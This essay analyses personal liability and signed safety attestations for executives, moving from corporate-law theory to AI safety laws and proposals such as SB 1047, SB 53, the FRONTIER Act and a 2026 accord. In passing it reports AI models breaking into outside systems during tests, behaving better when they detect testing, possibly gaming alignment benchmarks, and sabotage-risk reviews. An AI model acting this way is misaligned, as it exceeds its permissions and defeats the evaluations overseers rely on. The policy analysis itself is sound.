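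The result depends on the company being able to punish its executives severely enough, and often it can't. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked whether the government should punish employees whose employer is already liable. According to Arlen and Kraakman's summary, they found that public penalties on employees help when the employer's own power to penalize them is limited.

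In the battery example, suppose the company can only dismiss the executive and cancel $15 million of unpaid awards. The executive gains $20 million from silence and loses at most $15 million, so he or she comes out ahead even if the company is certain to find out. A larger fine on the company would give its board more reason to punish the executive, but would not increase the most the executive could lose. The government can make up the difference by fining, banning or imprisoning the executive.

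Prison is expensive. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), writing about environmental harm, count the cost of running prisons, the prisoner's lost time and the extra legal costs. They treat prison as a second-best penalty, useful when a person's limited assets or a legal cap makes fines too small. For a wealthy chief executive, the cap is usually the problem, since the standard maximum fine for a felony is $250,000.

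Polinsky and Shavell also proposed holding the company strictly liable, so that the price of its products reflects the harm they do, and penalizing employees only for negligence. In the battery example, an executive who ran a sensible test that missed the hazard would go unpunished, while the company would still pay for the fires.

Individual penalties cannot replace corporate ones, however. Arlen and Kornhauser argue in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that law deters partly by expressing social condemnation, and that corporate liability is vital to this effect, even for deterring individuals.

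### Indemnification and insurance

In the battery example, the threat works by a narrow margin. At q = 0.5, the executive again does better by staying silent once the personal loss falls below $40 million, so a company that covers more than $10 million of the executive's loss undoes the threat. Companies can cover such losses through indemnification, and through directors' and officers' insurance, which mainly pays for lawyers and settlements.

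Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, allows a company to cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and fines in a case brought by the government only if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was not against the company's interests. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. A conviction does not by itself prove that the officer failed this test.

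An executive who knowingly signs a false certification is very unlikely to qualify for indemnification. But a chief executive convicted under Park over a mouse infestation that nobody had reported might well qualify, and the company could then pay the fine. Indemnification therefore weakens financial penalties for ignorance more than those for lying. That is unfortunate because, in the model, the penalty for ignorance gets the test run.

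Federal law is stricter in some cases. The SEC's standard settlement forbids an officer to accept reimbursement from the company or an insurer for a penalty. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a settlement in which the body armor maker DHB Industries would have covered whatever two former executives owed under section 304. The court reasoned that the repayment would mean nothing if the company handed the money back. The 2023 stock exchange rules on recovering incentive pay also forbid companies to indemnify executives for the pay they lose.

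Legal costs are easier to pass on. A Delaware company can pay an officer's costs during a case if the officer promises to repay them if found not to qualify, and it must reimburse an officer who wins. Prosecutors used to press companies not to pay. The accounting firm KPMG gave in and stopped paying for former partners facing tax fraud charges. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 defendants because the government had interfered with their right to a lawyer. That seems right, since most people could not afford to defend themselves in a long fraud trial. But a well-funded defence also makes conviction less likely, which reduces the threat to guilty executives as well as innocent ones.

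Insurance has a similar gap. Policies normally exclude deliberate fraud, but typically only after a final court ruling, so an officer who settles first can usually stay covered. Insurance cannot cover a prison term, a criminal record or a ban from running public companies. These penalties are the most likely to keep L high, which supports the view of Admati and colleagues that criminal liability deters leaders more reliably than financial penalties.

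### Lawyers, hedged wording and junior staff

Other defences reduce the chance of punishment. An executive who is unsure whether to report a test result can ask a lawyer. If the lawyer hears all the facts and advises that the law does not require a report, the executive can argue that any failure to report was an honest mistake. This defence is strong against a charge of willful wrongdoing and often useful where the government must prove knowledge. Anyone who relies on it usually has to show the other side the advice, which discourages its use when the advice was mixed.

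*Global-Tech* shows a limit of this protection. The lawyer's letter did not protect Pentalpha, because its chief executive had withheld the most important fact from the lawyer, and the withholding became some of the best evidence against the company. Legal advice also does little for an officer charged under Park, because the prosecution does not have to prove what the officer believed. The jury convicted John Park even though he had consulted the company's head of legal affairs about the Baltimore warehouse.

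An executive can also report the hazard so vaguely that nobody notices it. Suppose the battery maker tells the regulator that its product "may show thermal variation under certain conditions". The launch goes ahead, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the sentence was false. If this reduces the chance of punishment to 0.1, the vague sentence costs the executive $5 million on average, while a plain warning costs $20 million. Raising the penalty does not help much, since L would have to exceed $200 million before the plain warning became cheaper. Better-drafted disclosure requirements are a more promising remedy.

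Junior staff can end up taking the blame even if nobody planned it. An engineer signs the test report, a compliance manager sends the regulator a summary, and the executive gives instructions only in conversation. If this lowers the chance that the executive is punished from 0.5 to 0.35, the expected loss falls to $17.5 million and the executive gains more by staying silent. The threat of punishment has then shifted to people who have less to gain from the launch and little power to stop it. Mark Forkner's trial over the 737 MAX shows how this can look from outside, whatever Boeing's senior managers actually knew.

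A company under investigation could correct this by naming the senior people involved. Coffee thinks corporate criminal liability could deter effectively but largely fails today, because companies can settle without a conviction and earn generous sentencing credit for compliance programs that didn't work. If a company can get such terms by naming an engineer, it has little reason to name its chief executive.

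### What the threat costs

Over-reporting is the most predictable drawback. Reporting the battery hazard was expensive because it stopped the launch, but most warnings are cheap. If a laboratory reading has a 2% chance of pointing to a real hazard, leaving it out costs the executive $500,000 on average at q = 0.5, and including it costs almost nothing. The executive therefore includes it, along with hundreds like it. But an expected penalty of $500,000 would not persuade the executive to make an admission that costs $20 million, so the threat produces trivial warnings much more readily than important ones. US banks, casinos and other financial businesses, which face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, together file more than four million reports a year.

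The regulator can limit over-reporting by setting a threshold for what to report and requiring the signer to put the most serious matters first. It can also treat a warning hidden among trivia as one the executive failed to give. These rules make over-reporting manageable, but someone at the agency still has to read the reports and decide whether the executive hid anything in them.

Excess caution is harder to correct. An executive who approves a useful product bears the risk of punishment but gets only a small part of the benefit to customers. If the penalty is heavy enough, the executive may delay a battery that is safer than anything now on sale. Arlen and Kraakman describe the same effect in companies, which spend too much on prevention and produce too little when expected penalties exceed the harm the companies cause. Arlen and Kraakman also note that very heavy penalties can lead cautious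 people to plead guilty to things they did not do.

The best reply is that the law can punish concealment and the failure to look without punishing the decision to launch. An executive who tests a battery properly, reports a small fire risk and then sells the battery would not be liable under a disclosure rule, even if a few batteries burn. The Park doctrine doesn't offer this protection, because the violation itself is the offence. A disclosure rule can still lead to some unnecessary tests, since a nervous executive will order another one whenever it is unclear what a court would call careless.

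Personal liability may also lead able people to decline the job or ask for more money to take it. Polinsky and Shavell's work suggests that companies in effect compensate employees, through higher wages, for the risk of liability for accidents. Arlen and Kraakman add that a company need not do this for deliberate wrongs that don't benefit it, because employees can avoid that liability by not committing them. A penalty for knowingly false statements should therefore add almost nothing to what an honest company pays its executives, and the company probably loses little if the penalty deters a candidate.

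A penalty for careless ignorance is different, because even a careful executive can worry that a jury will look back at a fire and see carelessness. Some good candidates will therefore stay away, and the job may go to people who are overconfident about their luck. Clear rules about which tests are enough would reassure the careful candidates. The company will have to pay more to attract the rest, but for a product that can burn down a house, the extra pay is likely to be small compared with the harm a skipped test could allow.

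## What do AI executives sign today, and what has been proposed?

No American law in force appears to require the head of an AI company to sign a statement about the safety of its models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but the penalties apply to the company. In 2024, California came close to requiring a personal signature. Early versions of that bill would have made it perjury to knowingly sign a false statement. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require outside auditors to sign, and would imprison an executive only for defying a government order to suspend or restrict a model.

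### SB 1047's sworn certification

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By July it covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with some heavily modified versions of them. The bill aimed to prevent critical harm, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage or a biological weapon that caused mass casualties. It required developers to write a safety protocol, test their models, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

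The July 3 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also required a certification of compliance every year. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign it under penalty of perjury, and the company had to send it to a new state agency. It had to include

- the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, and the result of the developer's own assessment of them,
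- the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if everyone followed it,
- how the signing officer had checked compliance, including what the officer had read, what tests supported the certification and which outsiders the company had relied on, and
- from 2028, the latest report by an outside auditor.

The third item goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley. Section 302 requires officers to certify that they evaluated their company's controls, but not to describe what they read. Under SB 1047, a chief technology officer who had seen only a two-page summary would have had to say so or lie under oath. Not knowing about a bad test result would still have been a defence to perjury, but the agency could have seen how little the officer had checked.

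The certification also had weak points. The company could choose who signed, so a chief executive could leave it to the chief technology officer, who probably knows more about the tests but may have less say over the launch date. The duty lasted only while a model was in commercial or public use, so a model kept for the company's own staff needed no annual certification. A separate sworn certification was not due until 30 days after a model's first release, when many people might already be using it.

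The bill would have given some protection to an officer, such as a chief technology officer, who refused the company's request to sign something false. It barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported violations to the state, and it counted corporate officers as employees.

### What perjury would have required

Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant willfully stated something as true while knowing it was false. The state's penal code also treats a flat assertion of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood, although an honest belief is still a defence. An AI executive would therefore have taken some risk by swearing to tests they knew nothing about. The code also bars a conviction if the only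 proof of falsity is one other person's testimony, so a single engineer's memory of a conversation would not have been enough without documents or a second witness.

Opponents described something much harsher. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the claim that software developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee how somebody would misuse their product. Another critic wrote that the new agency could jail people for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. Wiener replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that neither a harm caused by a model nor a wrong prediction about its performance would be perjury.

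Wiener was right about the law, but the opponents could have made a better argument. The officer had to certify compliance with the bill's entire main section, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Whether a risk is unreasonable is partly a judgment, and reasonable experts disagree about it. Suppose a chief technology officer writes to a colleague in May, "I'm honestly not sure this is safe enough", and signs in June after another round of tests. The officer has probably not committed perjury, but a prosecutor could quote that message to a jury. Officers who expected this might have stopped putting their doubts in writing, which would have left the company and the state worse informed.

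Brookings also reported a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause. It considered this less likely than opponents suggested, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and juries convict even less often. In its view, the threat of prosecution mostly impresses on people that they should tell the truth.

### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener removed the perjury clause from SB 1047 in August 2024. Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The certification became a "statement of compliance", which a senior officer would still have had to sign. It would have gone to California's attorney general because the amendments also dropped the planned agency. Lying in it would have had the same consequences as lying in other documents submitted to a California public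 agency, which Brookings describes as civil liability.

Another amendment limited the bill's own civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Before that, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, whether or not anyone was hurt. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. After the amendment, a developer that hid a bad test result would have owed no penalty under the bill until the danger became imminent. Regulators most need the information before that point, so this change probably weakened the bill's effect on candor more than the loss of the perjury clause did. Brookings noted that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had asked for the limit on when the attorney general could sue.

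Brookings doubted that dropping perjury would make much difference, because convictions are so rare. That is fair if the chance of conviction was close to zero. But even a small chance might have persuaded some signers to ask for the test results before signing, because a company can't shield an officer from prison as it can from a fine.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. His stated objection was not about executives' liability. Later state laws kept many of the bill's reporting requirements but dropped the officer's signature.

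### California, New York and Illinois

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, lists 34 provisions, none of which requires an officer to sign anything.

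The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A late amendment exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an honest statement can still break the law if the developer had no reasonable basis for it. For example, if a company announced that its model could not help anyone build a weapon, but had not tested for that, sincerely believing the claim would not qualify it for the exception.

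This standard punishes careless ignorance, which Sarbanes-Oxley's criminal certification does not. But the company pays the penalty, and legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation during the bill's passage. Any company large enough to owe the penalty takes in more than that in a day. An executive with $20 million at stake in a launch would lose nothing directly, and the board would have little financial reason to discipline anyone.

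New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general will then be able to seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed limits of $10 million and $30 million.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026 with the same limits as New York, but added a requirement for an auditor's signature. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied with the law. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The firm compares all three state laws and mentions no signature by an officer of the developer in any of them. The auditor must assess whether the company has named senior people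 to carry out its safety framework and given them enough power, but those people don't have to sign.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists the failures for which a large developer may have to pay a penalty, including not publishing a compliant report, not hiring an auditor and not reporting a serious incident.

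All three laws penalize a company's conduct as well as its statements, since a developer can be fined for failing to file a report. None of them applies a standard like the Park doctrine to individuals, because a chief executive is not liable merely for having authority over the tests.

### Who would sign under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal version of these rules, under a new official in the Department of Commerce. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026), showed its referral to two House committees that day and no further action as of early September.

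The bill requires signatures from two outsiders. A large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its published safety framework, and the lead auditor signs the results. A developer counts as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million in the past three years.

A very large developer, with $10 billion of AI spending and over $5 billion of revenue in the same period, must also hire a licensed verifier. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. At least every six months, the verifier's lead partner must certify that its report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the firm was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that it followed the government's rules. The report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so executives cannot soften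 it first.

The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems. The verifier's partner signs an opinion on whether those fixes are adequate, and the developer sends the opinion to the government with a report of its own. If the verifier later finds something misleading in the developer's report, it has seven days to tell the government. Nobody at the developer has to sign any of this. The developer must give the government three contacts, but the main one is responsible only for receiving inquiries.

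An outside auditor has the advantage of not earning a bonus when the model launches. But auditors know only what other people tell them, a weakness that also showed up when Boeing's technical pilot briefed aviation regulators. If a research team keeps a bad result off the company's shared drive, the lead auditor may sign an inaccurate report in good faith. The bill gives the verifier a right to unredacted records and access to staff, and fines the developer for refusing, but this helps only if the verifier knows what to ask for.

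### Who would pay

The company pays for breaches of the reporting rules, up to $1 million for each violation and each day it continues. That could be far more than the state penalties. If a court counted each day a false report stayed on the company's website as a violation, the penalty for 90 days could reach $90 million. The developer's lawyers would no doubt argue that the company made the statement only once, and the bill doesn't settle how to count violations in that case.

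What the government must prove depends on the document. The bill prohibits a developer from *knowingly* making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in the transparency report that accompanies a new model. This rule is weaker than California's because it doesn't cover a company that is unaware its claim is wrong because it never ran the relevant test. The bill also repeats California's good-faith exception, which adds little here because someone who knowingly misleads others is rarely acting in good faith.

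A stricter rule applies to the report that a very large developer files after each assessment. The company can owe a penalty for any material misrepresentation or omission in it, and the bill does not mention knowledge or good faith. A developer might therefore owe nothing for a careless error in a report to the public but up to $1 million a day for the same error in a report to the government. This looks more like uneven drafting than a deliberate choice, though there is a case for being strictest about what the regulator reads.

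The bill sets no personal penalty for the lead partner and lead auditor who sign. It forbids a verifier to knowingly make a material misrepresentation but sets no fine for doing so. The firm could lose its license, but it would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The signatures identify who is answerable, and the signers' reputations are at stake, but the bill leaves punishment to other laws.

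The general law on false statements would apply to anyone at a developer who knowingly put a falsehood into a quarterly risk summary for the Commerce Department. But without an officer's signature, prosecutors would have to work out which of the document's many editors had done so.

### The crime of defying an emergency order

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would put executives at personal risk in one situation, the violation of an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. Such an order could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who willfully violates the order, or willfully directs, induces or procures a violation, could go to prison for up to 10 years and pay up to $1 million per violation.

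If the Secretary orders a company to stop using a model internally and the chief executive then tells the engineers to keep it running, the chief executive has directed a violation and could go to prison. The engineers may be liable too, because an emergency order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them. Anyone bound by the order who violates it could owe a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. This is the only civil penalty in the bill that could clearly fall on an individual at the developer.

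Like the Park doctrine, the offence punishes conduct, but it differs in almost every other way. The executive must know about the order and choose to defy it, so authority over the engineers isn't enough. The executive would also struggle to claim a lack of fair notice, because the order has to describe what it restricts and set a timeline for compliance.

However, this crime does not cover hiding the danger in the first place, because the government can issue an order only after it learns of the danger. If the chief executive had hidden the alarming test results the previous Friday, there would have been no order on Monday to violate. The offence may even encourage concealment in a narrow way, because an executive who tells the government about an imminent danger risks an order backed by prison, while one who keeps quiet risks a fine on the company. A personal penalty for concealment would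 remove that imbalance.

### What the states could still require

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what this provision targets.

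The bill would very probably also prevent a state from reviving SB 1047's certification. The first area covers disclosure to a state of how a developer assesses or manages catastrophic risk, which would include a signed safety attestation. States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as those against fraud or perjury. But a perjury law applies only to sworn statements and doesn't require anyone to make one. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, any requirement for AI executives to sign an attestation would have to come from Congress or a federal agency.

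### The September 2026 accord and other proposals

On September 29, 2026, two years after the SB 1047 veto, six AI executives and President Trump signed a safety document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

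The accord describes four layers of protection that a company should have: controls that monitor its models' abilities and behavior, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure somebody fixes the problems they find. It came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing.

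These layers closely resemble those that Sarbanes-Oxley created for financial reports, but they lack the certification. The executives agreed that companies should have controls, but nobody has to state each quarter that the controls exist or work. A promise about the future is also much harder to prove false than a statement of fact. If one of the six companies never set up its board committee, the accord would not give a court grounds to find that its executive had lied.

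Trump called the agreement morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the agreement was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

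The accord could still have indirect legal force. If a company told customers or investors that it was following the accord when it wasn't, it might face a deception claim under existing law. That liability would come from the later statement, and the person who made it might not be the one who signed at the White House.

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law that would make it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its own safety framework, partly because a clear ban would let whistleblower protections cover employees who reported such a lie. SB 53 later enacted a similar rule, also directed at the company.

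Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a framework that includes a named safety officer. Naming someone gives regulators a person to contact and makes it harder for everyone at the company to claim that safety was someone else's job. But the officer can also become a convenient person to blame, especially if they cannot delay a launch and the chief executive doesn't have to sign as well.

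### Which AI companies already file Section 302 certifications

Some AI executives already certify their companies' reports to investors. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are publicly traded in the United States, so their chief executives and finance chiefs file Section 302 certifications. Pichai, Zuckerberg and Huang had therefore been signing documents with legal consequences for years before they signed the accord. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so any certification that covers it would come from SpaceX.

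OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important frontier developers, were still private at the end of September 2026. They were therefore outside the Sarbanes-Oxley certification system, although fraud law still applied when they raised money. Basu reported that Anthropic's prospectus for a stock market listing had leaked, with a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

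A listing would change that, and executives would have to sign even before the first quarterly report. When a company formally files to sell shares to the public, its chief executive, its finance chief and most of its directors must sign the registration statement, which contains the prospectus. If the statement is materially misleading when the sale goes ahead, investors can sue the people who signed it. The signers can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it. Unlike the criminal certification under Sarbanes-Oxley, this defense gives them a direct reason to look for problems, because an officer who never asked will struggle to show a reasonable investigation.

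These documents are written for investors, though they do cover safety. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning that broad protects the company well if something goes wrong, but a safety regulator can learn almost nothing from it about a particular model.

The same limit applies to companies that are already public, because their reports need to mention a safety problem only if it is material to investors. At a company the size of Alphabet, one model's poor result on a test of dangerous biological knowledge might not visibly affect profits, in which case its officers could properly certify a report that left it out. The result would more easily be material at a company whose whole business is a few models. That is a reason to expect Anthropic's certified reports, if it goes public, to disclose somewhat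 more about safety problems than Alphabet's.

### One hidden test result

Suppose testers find that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. The chief executive tells them to leave this out of the public safety report, which says the tests found no significant danger. The company releases the model, and nobody has been hurt yet. The table shows the consequences under each measure on its own, assuming it applies to the company and is fully in effect.

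| Measure | Who signs about safety | What the company could owe for the false report | What the chief executive could face |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 text | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation | Perjury, after signing a certification that repeats the lie |
| SB 1047, as vetoed | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Nothing under the bill unless the threat is imminent | No criminal charge under the bill |
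| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | No officer of the developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Lead auditor | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Lead auditor and, at the largest companies, the verifier's lead partner | Up to $1 million per violation, possibly for each day | Nothing, unless the executive defies an emergency order |
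| September 2026 accord | Six company executives, once | Nothing | Nothing |

Even under the July 2024 text, the chief executive could have avoided perjury by letting a chief technology officer who hadn't heard about the result sign instead. The chief technology officer would have sworn to a false certification in good faith, and neither of them would clearly have committed the offence. Sarbanes-Oxley makes this harder because it requires both the chief executive and the finance chief to sign.

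## What would a safety attestation have to say to change disclosure?

An attestation deters lying only about things that somebody can check. Sarbanes-Oxley could rely on accounting to make checking possible. When a chief executive certifies accounts that include $3 million worth of pumps, accounting rules set how to value the pumps and an auditor can count them. If the pumps don't exist, the company will eventually run short of stock or cash and have to correct its books.

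A statement that an AI model poses a low risk of catastrophe has much less to support it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra considers the companies' current safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' published frameworks against risk management practice in other dangerous industries. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept, often because they used unmeasurable terms like "severe" or "acceptable".

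A false statement about risk may also never come to light. Suppose a chief executive privately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% a year but signs a statement that it is 0.1%. If the 5% is right, there is still about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten years pass without a catastrophe and the statement looks fine. Accounting errors surface far more often, as the hundreds of restatements after 2004 showed.

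Test results and near misses are easier to check than overall risk. The wording of an attestation therefore matters even more in AI than in finance, because it determines whether the signer vouches for facts that can be checked against records or only for an opinion.

### Facts, processes and beliefs

An officer could attest to a **fact**, such as "we ran these twelve tests on this model in May, and these were the results". If that is false, computer logs and the people who ran the tests can prove it within days, and no catastrophe has to happen first. The main weakness is selection. A company that ran a test five times and listed only the best result has told the truth about that result, so the attestation has to list every run, including abandoned ones. The results can also mislead an honest signer, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. METR (2026),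 a nonprofit that tests frontier models, raised this problem in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

A **process** attestation covers how information moves through the company, such as "every finding above this threshold reached me, and I reported it". A single unreported finding above the threshold disproves it. This form is best suited to cases where a bad result is known three levels below the chief executive but never reaches the top.

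A signer can be wrong about a process in good faith. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. The company came across them in August while preparing files for METR and found a fourth incident. An executive who had sworn in July that the list was complete would have been honest but mistaken. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An attestation should therefore state which records the company searched and how, because a signer can vouch for a search more safely than for a complete list.

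Finally, an attestation could state a **belief**, such as "I judge the risk to be low". This is the hardest kind to prove false, and the best guide to how a court might treat it is the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. When it sold shares in 2005, it said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later alleged that some of the payments under those contracts were kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought shares sued. The appeals court let the case go ahead on the ground that the opinion had turned out to be wrong.

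The justices held that this was not enough, because someone who says "I believe" and does believe it has not lied. Investors can still challenge an opinion on three grounds. The speaker may not have held it. It may contain a false statement of fact, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2015) notes in its summary. Or the speaker may have left out facts about how the opinion was formed, misleading a reasonable reader about its basis.

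Justice Elena Kagan gave examples of this last kind. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful misleads investors if it never consulted a lawyer, or if it knows that the federal government takes the opposite view. But it does not have to mention that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved.

In an AI safety attestation, a chief executive's statement that the risk is "low" would be false if the executive believed it was high. "Low, because our monitors read every transcript" would be false if the monitors read only a tenth of them. "Low" with no explanation would be misleading if nobody had analyzed the risk. The example of the junior lawyer fits AI less well because the field has no agreed methods, so one tester's objection may be the most useful thing the regulator could hear.

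Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how an omission can matter. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public sentence matched the company's best guess, so it would be unfair to call it a lie, but a reader who saw only that sentence would have thought the matter more settled than Anthropic did. The number mattered to the company's own warning system, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

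*Omnicare* interprets the law on selling securities, so it doesn't automatically govern a safety filing, but it already matters to some AI companies. Anthropic had filed a registration statement with the SEC by late October (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), and any opinion about safety in it is subject to *Omnicare*. Kagan also said that a company can avoid liability for omissions either by disclosing the basis of its opinion or by making clear how tentative it is. The second option is reasonable for investors, who can refuse to buy. But a safety regulator would learn little from a tentative "low", so a statute should require signers to disclose the basis of their opinions.

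### New York's acknowledgment of noncompliance

New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to certify their cybersecurity every year since 2018. Signers of the original form had to attest that they had reviewed the documents, reports and opinions they needed, according to a post on the legal site JD Supra. The law firm BakerHostetler explains that a company could not certify on this form if it had found any noncompliance during the year, however minor or quickly fixed. An executive whose company had found one outdated server, for example, would have had to either sign a false certification or file nothing.

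Since an amendment in November 2023, the rule, 23 NYCRR 500.17, has let a company either certify that it *materially* complied or file an acknowledgment of noncompliance. The acknowledgment must identify every section the company did not materially comply with, describe the nature and extent of each failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has been fixed. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign whichever form the company files. The company must also keep the supporting documents for five years, according to *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a guide for insurance agents from the trade association Big I New York.

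This improves on Sarbanes-Oxley, which gives an officer who cannot honestly certify a report no lawful form to sign instead. The acknowledgment gives a security chief a specific document to show a reluctant chief executive. But signing it does not guarantee leniency. The department can reduce a penalty for cooperation and good faith, but a company that admits a failure has still given it the evidence for a case. The department does not appear to publish how many companies choose the acknowledgment, so it is hard to know whether the option has made them more candid.

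New York's Department of Financial Services has enforced its cybersecurity certification rule against companies. In 2022 the vision insurer EyeMed paid $4.5 million after hackers got into a mailbox whose login nine employees shared. The department also found that four years of the company's certifications had been improper, but the settlement imposed no penalty on the officers who signed them.

### Britain's named duties

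Britain's Senior Managers Regime began in 2016 for banks and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Parliament created it after investigators of the financial crisis and the rigging of the Libor interest rate struggled to establish which executive had been responsible for what. Each firm gives the regulators a statement of every senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulator can penalize that manager only if it proves that the manager did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The original plan made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect, so the regime is much gentler than the Park doctrine.

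A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told. The duty applies even if there is no form to complete and the regulator has not asked. Sarbanes-Oxley contains no disclosure duty this broad.

In its 2020 evaluation, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behavior. Firms have a reason to answer their own supervisor favorably, and the result doesn't show that anyone disclosed more. Penalties have been rare. The consultancy Bovill obtained figures in 2020 showing 34 Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigations of senior managers and one resulting fine.

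In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the bank's main supplier was ready. He had received assurances from the supplier, much as an American chief executive receives sub-certifications, but the regulator did not accept that relying on them amounted to reasonable steps.

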